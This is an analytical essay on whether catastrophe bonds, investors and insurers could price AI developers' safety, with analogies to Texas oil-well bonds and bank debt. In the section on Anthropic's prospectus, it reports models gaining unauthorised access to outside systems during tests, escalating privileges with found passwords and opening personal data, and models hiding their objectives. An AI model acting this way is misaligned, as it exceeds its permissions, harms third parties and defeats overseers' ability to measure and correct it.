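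A claim on a bankrupt company is worth little, so the surety has to choose its customers carefully. According to the American Economic Association, the premium depended on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The Railroad Commission of Texas also accepts cash or a bank's letter of credit, but a small producer that cannot get a bond may have trouble getting either.

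A surety would probably look first at an AI developer's finances. It might charge a rich but reckless developer less than a careful start-up, because the rich one could repay the surety for any claims it paid. The premium would then be a poor measure of the danger each developer poses. If a disaster ruined the developer, the surety would recover almost nothing and bear the loss much as bond investors do.

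An AI catastrophe bond could still adopt the idea of repayment by requiring a developer that survived the disaster to pay investors back over several years. Victims would get their money promptly, and the developer would still bear any loss it could afford. Investors would accept a lower coupon because they might recover some of their principal. But few developers would volunteer for such a contract, so a law would probably have to require it.

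### How an AI giant resembles a small driller

Four-fifths of the producers in Boomhower's data each had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. Anthropic now takes in that much within minutes. The rule had little effect on the largest fifth of producers. At first sight, this suggests that compulsory bonds would drive out AI start-ups and leave the leading developers unaffected.

But the judgment-proof problem depends on a company's size relative to the harm it can do. A Texas producer at the top of the smallest fifth had revenue of about $26,600 a year, and the damage from one orphan well was around 4.5 times that. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year, so a $300 billion disaster would be almost as large relative to its revenue.

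Large oil producers also have a protection that AI developers lack. In Boomhower's theoretical model, accidents at different sites are independent, so a company with many wells can pay for accidents at some with income from the others. An AI developer may serve all its customers with one model, so a single flaw could cause harm everywhere the model is used at the same time.

The comparison is weaker for pricing. Every well eventually needs plugging, and a surety can count a producer's idle wells and look up what the work costs. Nobody can do the same for a disaster that has never happened. The Texas study is therefore a good argument for making companies prove they can pay, but it offers little evidence about whether investors could tell a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe from a 3% risk.

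Texas law also helped by putting the state's claim for environmental costs ahead of secured lenders' claims when a producer goes bankrupt. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could pledge its chips and data centres to lenders and leave little for victims beyond the bond.

### Bonds that became too small

Texas did not keep the bonds in line with the cost of plugging wells. Producers who bond wells individually post $2 per foot of depth, while the regulator estimated the average plugging cost in 2024 at about $16 per foot, according to Oil & Gas Watch. At those rates, a 5,000-foot well would have a $10,000 bond and cost about $80,000 to plug. The lawyer John McFarland traces the bond amounts to a statute that legislators last revised in 1991. By May 2025, Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths,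 and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of cleaning them up at a record $202 million.

A fixed amount would probably go out of date much faster in AI. Utah's new approach to oil wells may be a better model. The Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that companies there with more wells at risk of being orphaned must post larger bonds, while safer companies can keep paying lower rates. An AI law could raise the required cover when a developer trains a more capable model.

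Producers can also pass their obligations to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to change hands and to go to companies with less revenue. Such a sale can make sense because a small company with lower costs may keep an old well running longer. But it can also let a rich company escape the cost of plugging the well.

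The NBER's research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. The gap was larger when the buyer was small. An AI developer could similarly move its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets, or license a model to a start-up that would go bankrupt after the first large claim.

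On the podcast Resources Radio, Armitage recommended requiring enough cover from the start of a well's life. For AI, that could mean posting the bond before training begins and keeping it in force whoever runs the model.

### Lenders with no share in the winnings

In Texas, much of the pressure on producers came from the law, because a producer without cover lost its licence. Bank regulators have hoped that prices alone could do more to discourage risk-taking. They favoured subordinated debt, a loan that a failed bank repays only after it has repaid depositors and other senior creditors. Its holders earn fixed interest, so they gain nothing extra if a gamble succeeds but may lose everything if it fails. In theory, they should charge a risky bank more, which should lead its managers to take fewer risks.

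Bliss points out in *Market discipline and subordinated debt* that the public fund that insures deposits has a stake similar to that of subordinated debt holders, since both bear losses and get no share of the profits. Some reformers therefore wanted to make large banks sell this debt regularly. Others wanted supervisors to step in automatically when its yield rose too high.

Buyers of an AI catastrophe bond would be in much the same position as these lenders. But subordinated debt, unlike an AI catastrophe bond, raises money that the issuer can use. A higher yield therefore raises a bank's funding costs directly, so market discipline should work more easily on banks than on AI developers.

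### Prices and the chance of a rescue

Lenders have little reason to study a bank's risks if they expect the government to repay them. After the US government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, many investors had reason to think the largest banks were too big to fail. Studies covering the early and mid-1980s found no clear link between a bank's risks and the spread on its subordinated debt. The authorities then began rescuing insured banks without protecting all their creditors, and in 1991 Congress required them to deal with failed banks at the lowest cost.

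Spreads began to follow risk more closely. Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, examined the years from 1983 to 1991 and concluded that investors had responded rationally to the change in rescue policy. They found strong evidence that investors could tell one large bank's risks from another's, but warned that this did not prove markets could control banks.

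*A Reconsideration of the Risk Sensitivity of U.S. Banking Organization Subordinated Debt* (Covitz, Hancock and Kwast, 2004) suggests that the spreads in early studies came disproportionately from safer banks, because a risky bank may avoid selling debt when investors would charge it too much. After correcting for this, the paper found that spreads on newly issued debt reflected risk even between 1985 and 1987, when investors had most reason to expect a rescue.

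Voluntary AI catastrophe bonds would have the same problem. The most dangerous developers might choose not to issue them, and the prices of the other developers' bonds would make the industry look safer than it was. Requiring every developer to sell a bond on a regular schedule would prevent this.

A government might well rescue a leading AI developer, particularly if the armed forces or much of the economy depended on its models. That would protect the developer's ordinary lenders, so they would have less reason to worry about a disaster. But buyers of an AI catastrophe bond would still lose their principal, because the disaster triggers the bond whether or not the developer goes bankrupt. In this respect the bond is better than subordinated debt. However, if a bond pays out only after a court award, investors might get their money back when the government compensates the victims and they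 drop their lawsuits.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001) found in *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* that government bank examiners uncovered useful information that debt prices did not immediately reflect. Outside investors would probably miss more at AI developers, which have no equivalent of banks' detailed quarterly accounts for the dangers of their models.

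### Whether managers acted on the prices

*Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2001) divides market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a company's condition and that prices promptly reflect them. Influence means that managers respond to a fall in price by correcting the problem. Most earlier research on market discipline in banking had tested only monitoring.

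To test whether investors influence bank managers, Bliss and Flannery collected quarterly data on 107 US bank holding companies from 1986 to early 1998. They examined whether changes in the companies' share and bond prices were followed by changes in 18 measures of managers' actions, such as raising dividends or expanding the bank. They also checked whether those actions tended to raise the value of the shares or bonds. Managers' actions were often related to earlier price movements, but the researchers found no clear case in which the response helped investors. In the few cases with a statistically detectable effect, the response appeared to hurt them.

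In the journal version, Bliss and Flannery (2002) report some patterns consistent with helpful influence but no strong evidence that investors regularly affected managers' decisions. They conclude that day-to-day influence remains "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence".

This is a warning for AI catastrophe bonds, but it does not show that prices have no effect. If a manager avoids a risk because she expects investors to punish it, the price does not fall and researchers cannot observe the investors' influence. Banks also have supervisors who can act before investors do, so investors might have more influence in a less regulated industry. Share and bond prices often moved in opposite directions, which gave managers conflicting signals.

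Later research found that bank managers responded more to the stock market. Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2014), in *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies*, report that managers adjusted important parts of their strategy after the stock market signalled high risk or a low valuation compared with similar banks. But Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016), using data from 2007 and 2013, found that the stock market rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest US financial institutions. If managers at AI developers respond to their share price, they too may be responding to investors who want them to move faster.

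Bliss adds that managers can ignore the price of their company's securities if the company's own income covers its plans. Among AI developers, Google can pay for much of its work with income from its other businesses, while OpenAI depends on raising money.

A regulator could supply the missing influence by ordering extra tests or delaying a release when a bond's spread rose sharply. Some of the bank proposals worked this way. But Bliss found that yield spreads were poor predictors of a bank's credit rating, because they also reflected factors such as how easily investors could resell the debt. A regulator who relied on the spread alone would raise many false alarms.

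### Bonds that disappear in a crisis

After the 2008 financial crisis, banks began to sell bonds that absorb losses before the bank fails. If the bank's capital falls too low, some of these bonds convert into shares, and others lose part or all of their value. Both kinds resemble catastrophe bonds more closely than ordinary subordinated debt does, but they affect banks' risk-taking differently.

Suppose a bank's shares are worth $20 billion, and its managers are considering a gamble that is equally likely to gain $8 billion or lose $10 billion. Without special bonds, the gamble costs shareholders $1 billion on average, so they should oppose it. The table shows what happens if the bank has $10 billion of bonds that absorb the loss. In the conversion case, bondholders receive 80% of the shares.

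| Type of bond | Shareholders' result if the gamble wins | If it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$8 billion | −$10 billion | −$1 billion |
| Written off | +$8 billion | $0 | +$4 billion |
| Converted into shares | +$8 billion | −$16 billion | −$4 billion |

When the bank writes the bonds off, its debt falls by as much as it lost, and the old shareholders still own the whole bank. They now favour the gamble, unless investors demanded a high enough return on the bonds in advance and could stop the bank from changing its plans afterwards. If the bonds convert into shares instead, the old shareholders keep only a fifth of the bank, so they prefer not to gamble.

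An AI catastrophe bond works like the type of bank bond that the bank writes off when a trigger is met. It could instead convert into shares in the developer, which would make the existing owners pay for the disaster by diluting their stakes. This would deter them most from risking disasters that the company could survive, since shares in a ruined developer would be worth nothing.

The largest test of such bonds came in March 2023, when the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over its failing rival Credit Suisse. The regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of these bonds, while its shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion. Many bondholders had expected shareholders to lose everything first. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the order was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

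The bonds absorbed losses as intended, but they had not prevented years of scandals and losses at Credit Suisse. We cannot tell from one bank whether it would have behaved even worse without them. The legal fight is more directly relevant to AI, because investors and a regulator were still arguing over a trigger more than two years after the event, and a bank's condition is much easier to measure than the cause of an AI disaster.

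### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's 2025 review, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to keep policyholders careful, through inspections, conditions and risk-based premiums, outweigh moral hazard. The review finds the most room for insurance to reduce harm where companies took too little care to begin with, for example because they were racing for market share, expected a government rescue or were overconfident. It finds less room where accidents injure a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

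Insurers can also have a reason to pay for safety measures that no single policyholder would buy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects the houses next door. The owner gets no reward for protecting them, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims. An investor who held only one AI developer's bond would be more like the homeowner, with little reason to fund safety research that also helped other developers.

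Workers' compensation is one of Trout's strongest cases. In the 1910s American states made employers clearly liable for injuries at work. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But machinery also improved over those years, and no comparison like Boomhower's separates the insurers' contribution from the effect of the new laws. Still, the case supports Trout's view that insurers do more good when the law makes clear who must pay.

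After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the risk of a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to prevent the next attack. Trout therefore recommends disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes.

Nuclear power is the better comparison for rare disasters. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. Trout judges that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, even though they had very little data. He also partly credits them with a more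 than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents, though they worked alongside a public regulator with its own inspectors and rules.

Trout argues that the risk from AI should be easier to price than the risk from nuclear power was, because anyone with access to an AI system can stress-test it cheaply while it is running. Such tests would help an insurer or a bond investor compare two models' ordinary failures. But if a model misbehaved in 100 of 10,000 tests, the investor would still have to guess how often that misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe.

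## How investors and insurers treat AI developers' risk today

AI developers already raise money from investors and buy ordinary insurance. If careful developers got better terms, developers would already face some of the pressure that advocates of AI catastrophe bonds want to create. Anthropic disclosed several safety incidents between July and September 2026, published a prospectus with many warnings in October and listed its shares in November. There is little sign that the incidents or the warnings made it more expensive for the company to raise money.

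### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks to buyers in a prospectus. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover such risks. SpaceX, a rival developer that listed in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus yet.

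Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the less familiar danger that a misaligned model could undermine the company's own work or the training of later models, since Claude writes much of its code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. That would be a problem for the safety index that Reti and Weil propose, which would depend on such measurements.

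*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus also covers incidents from the summer, in which four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, though in September it had judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted signs that the systems were real.

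A prospectus exists to protect investors, so harm to the public matters in it mainly when it hurts the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing has little about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic also lists caution as a business risk. Extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,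 interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission and the people it affects against shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares for that reason, which would penalize the company for putting safety ahead of profit. An investor could therefore mark the shares down because Anthropic seemed reckless or because it seemed too careful.

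The length of a company's risk warnings is a poor measure of the danger it poses, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. By Mills's figures, Anthropic used 69,800 words to describe its risks, and Meta used 15,600 when it went public. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't seen as a threat to humanity, used 50,400.

### Selling shares after the incidents

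Risk did not deter investors from buying Anthropic's shares when it went public. The company sold them at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). That valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed the first day at just over $97, even though American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

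The incidents may still have lowered Anthropic's share price, since the shares might have sold for $90 without them. Two valuations six months apart cannot show whether this happened. Mowshowitz notes that revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter alone, which could easily have masked any drop in price caused by the break-ins.

Fear of extinction would also be hard to detect in share prices. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Believing him would give investors no reason to prefer another company's shares, because extinction would make all shares worthless.

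Meta and Google had listed shares when their own incidents became public. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. But for a company worth more than $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion from such an incident would be less than 0.1% of its value, which is smaller than the ordinary daily movement in its share price.

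A break-in also shows how capable a model is, and some investors might see a model that can enter a company's network unaided as a better product. Even a rise in the share price would therefore not prove that investors were indifferent to safety.

### How to measure investors' reaction

Economists usually approach such questions with an event study, which compares a company's share price just after some news with what they would otherwise have expected:

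abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the wider market's movement

If an incident persuaded shareholders that Anthropic had an extra 1% chance of being ruined, its shares should fall by about 1%, or $15 billion at the listing valuation. But if other news typically moved the shares by 3% a day, the random movement over three days would be about 5.2%. Researchers would then need around 100 similar incidents to distinguish an average fall of 1% from chance, or about five if the average fall were 5%.

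The study would also have to look at rivals' share prices. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could affect Anthropic, even if its own models were not involved. If all AI shares fell after one developer's incident, investors would be punishing careful developers along with the careless one. Market discipline would work better if shares in the developer at fault fell and shares in its safer rivals rose.

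Regulators' decisions would need to be analyzed separately. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus discloses an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. CBS News reported in October that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. If Anthropic's shares fell when the agency acted but not when the company first disclosed an incident, the pressure would come mostly from the law.

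Researchers might be able to study past incidents instead of waiting for new ones. Mowshowitz reports that, before Anthropic's shares were listed, prediction markets implied a fall of about 4% in the company's value on its third-quarter revenue news. If those markets were already open in the summer, researchers could check how they moved on the days Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. Four incidents would still be too few to detect a small effect.

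### What lenders worry about

Lenders don't share in a developer's success, so a break-in that demonstrates a model's abilities should please them less than it pleases shareholders. However, financial authorities now worry mostly that AI will earn too little. Reuters reported in November that the Bank of England had warned about heavy borrowing for AI. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and noted that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

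High borrowing costs could make an AI developer less careful if they reflect lenders' doubts about its profits. The developer can reassure those lenders by releasing models sooner and selling more, whereas an early release might alarm lenders who feared a catastrophe.

Anthropic's first known credit rating seems to have been based on its finances. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports, citing documents seen by the Financial Times, that Kroll Bond Rating Agency gave the company a BB+ in June, one step below investment grade. The agency saw revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast, but not free cash flow, and it used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The article does not mention the company's safety record.

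Other analysts have focused on whether Anthropic can pay its bills. PitchBook (2026) treats Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers of computing power as a risk that would affect its share price. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) reports that fund managers expect a BB rating and that the company has promised to spend $900.9 billion by 2045.

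The rating accompanied a $35 billion loan to buy chips. Only about $4.4 billion of the loan depended on Anthropic's ability to repay, because Broadcom, which makes the chips, guaranteed the rest. Most of the lenders therefore had little reason to study Anthropic. Broadcom had a reason to examine Anthropic's risks, but it also profits from selling the chips.

The unguaranteed debt paid about 8.5% and the guaranteed debt 5.75%. The gap of 2.75 percentage points has to cover every reason Anthropic might fail to repay. A lender who saw a 0.5% yearly chance of a catastrophe wiping out the debt would want roughly half a percentage point of extra interest, but outsiders couldn't separate that half-point from the rest of the gap.

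If safety did affect these prices, much more money would be at stake than with the first AI catastrophe bonds. Banks are preparing another $60 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips, including $18 billion of junior debt, which would be repaid only after the senior debt. The table compares some possible rewards for a better safety record.

| Source of money or cover | Assumed improvement | Value to the sponsor or seller |
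|---|---|---|
| $81.3 billion of shares | Price 1% higher | $813 million, once |
| $18 billion of junior debt | Yield one percentage point lower | $180 million a year |
| $100 million AI catastrophe bond at Reti and Weil's price | Yearly risk of disaster cut from 2% to 1% | $5 million a year |

Investors might not grant any of these improvements, but the table suggests that credit ratings could strongly influence developers. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reports that the two companies' bankers are pressing for investment-grade ratings, which would let the companies borrow more cheaply from pension funds and life insurers. The companies would listen to a rating agency that took safety seriously. But the agency's job would be to estimate lenders' losses, so it would still ignore most of the damage that a ruined developer could not pay for.

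Anthropic's shareholders would also have to rely on the price, because they have little power to replace its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. This arrangement also protects the managers from shareholders who want them to move faster.

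### Exclusions and silent cover

Insurers seem more worried than investors. Most of their current exposure to AI is silent cover, where an existing policy would pay for damage involving AI even though the insurer never considered AI when setting the premium. Customers that use AI carelessly therefore pay the same as those that use it carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, so insurers' unpriced exposure has probably grown quickly too.

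Insurers have begun to remove AI cover from their policies. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to do so in 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Approval doesn't require an insurer to exclude AI, but CSIS expects exclusions to become common when companies next renew their policies.

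CSIS, a Washington think tank, bases its explanation on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. The assessment found that generative AI fails three of nine standard criteria for insurability outright and strains most of the others. The largest possible loss is too great, insurers do not know how often losses will occur, and they cannot see how their customers use AI.

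CSIS considers the lack of information the most fundamental failure. Suppose half of an insurer's customers average $10,000 a year in AI losses and the other half average $90,000, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. If it charges everyone $50,000, the careful customers have good reason to leave, and the insurer then has to charge $90,000 to cover the losses of those who stay. The insurer may find it simpler not to offer the cover.

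Some underwriters, the people who decide which risks an insurer accepts, may not see a problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents. The paper infers that underwriters are too optimistic. That may be right, but the two surveys do not directly contradict each other, because a company's controls can be adequate without being mature.

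### Refusing everyone alike

CSIS describes the exclusions as "regulating by withdrawal" and cites Iranian oil as an example of how powerful withdrawal can be. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted. But the measure was meant to stop the trade rather than make it safer, so it stopped tankers regardless of how well they were maintained.

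An AI exclusion has the same weakness, because a company that picks the safest model and tests it for months loses the same cover as one that does neither. Exclusions show that insurers are nervous about AI, but they don't reward a developer for being safer than its rivals.

They also apply to the companies that use AI, so they affect the developer only indirectly. Customers might buy less or ask the developer to bear more of the losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given some unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover specified losses. Such a promise could give a developer more reason to be careful than anything its customers' insurers now do. But CSIS notes that AI companies often cap their liability by contract and leave the rest of the risk with the customer.

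AI developers carry little insurance for their size. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI can get only about $300 million of cover. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The company warns that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Reti and Weil estimate that the first AI catastrophe bonds would add at most about $100 million of cover per developer.

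Sellers reports that Anthropic's premium is rising for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers a company's leaders when someone sues them. Insurers may be charging for the danger of AI, but companies often pay more for this cover when they list their shares, because new shareholders can sue. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's safety record affects its premiums.

### Policies priced on tests

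A few insurers examine the AI they cover. CSIS reports that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and that Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before it offers cover. CFC, another specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. Such products typically cap payouts at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

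*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers use test scores in place of the claims records they lack. For example, a company might use an AI agent to handle a million customer requests a year. If tests suggest that the agent makes a costly mistake once in 10,000 requests, and each mistake costs $2,000, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. A rival model that makes half as many mistakes would reduce it to $100,000. If the insurer lowered the premium accordingly, the company would have a good reason to choose the safer model, and its developer would win more business.

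This could work well for frequent, fairly small mistakes. But the paper also advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. The exclusion would protect insurers from ruin but leave uncovered some of the failures for which developers are most responsible. The premium would then depend mainly on the customer's own safeguards.

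Some of the case for these policies comes from people who would profit from them. Trout, the paper's lead author, works for a company that sells AI insurance, and CSIS takes its figures on the growth of AI lawsuits from Testudo, which also sells it. Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI is dangerous enough to insure and that tests are good enough to price the risk. A more independent check would be whether customers with better test scores later make fewer claims.

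### Asking insurers to price an imaginary disaster

Carpenter proposes that insurers estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe without offering to cover one. The US Treasury already runs a similar exercise for terrorism, in which officials describe a hypothetical attack and insurers calculate how much they would have to pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests using the terrorism programme for AI.

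The exercise would help expose silent cover. If the Treasury described an AI-assisted attack that closed a payments network for a week, each insurer would have to work out which of its policies would pay. Officials could then add up the losses and see whether a few insurers would bear most of them. Buyers of an AI catastrophe bond would also have a better idea of the damage the same event would do.

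A bond's price depends on both how likely the disaster is and how much it would cost. Insurers know their own policies well but know much less about the chance that an AI system will cause a given disaster. If insurers agreed that an attack would cost $40 billion but their estimates of its yearly chance ranged from 0.1% to 2%, the expected loss would range from $40 million to $800 million a year. A range that wide would be a good reason not to trust any single estimate.

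Insurers would also need a reason to answer carefully. The government could require each of them to sell a small amount of real cover at the price it quoted. An insurer that quoted 0.1% but believed the chance was 2% would receive $1,000 a year for $1 million of cover and expect to pay out $20,000. To stop insurers from quoting too high, the government could require them to buy cover at slightly below their selling price.

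An average price for the whole industry would still not reward a careful developer. The Treasury could come closer to doing so by asking insurers to estimate the chance of the same disaster for two developers, one that lets outsiders monitor its models and one that does not. If insurers put the yearly chance of a $40 billion loss at 0.3% with monitoring and 0.5% without it, they would value the monitoring at $80 million a year. A regulator could use that difference to set a lower fee for developers that accept monitoring.
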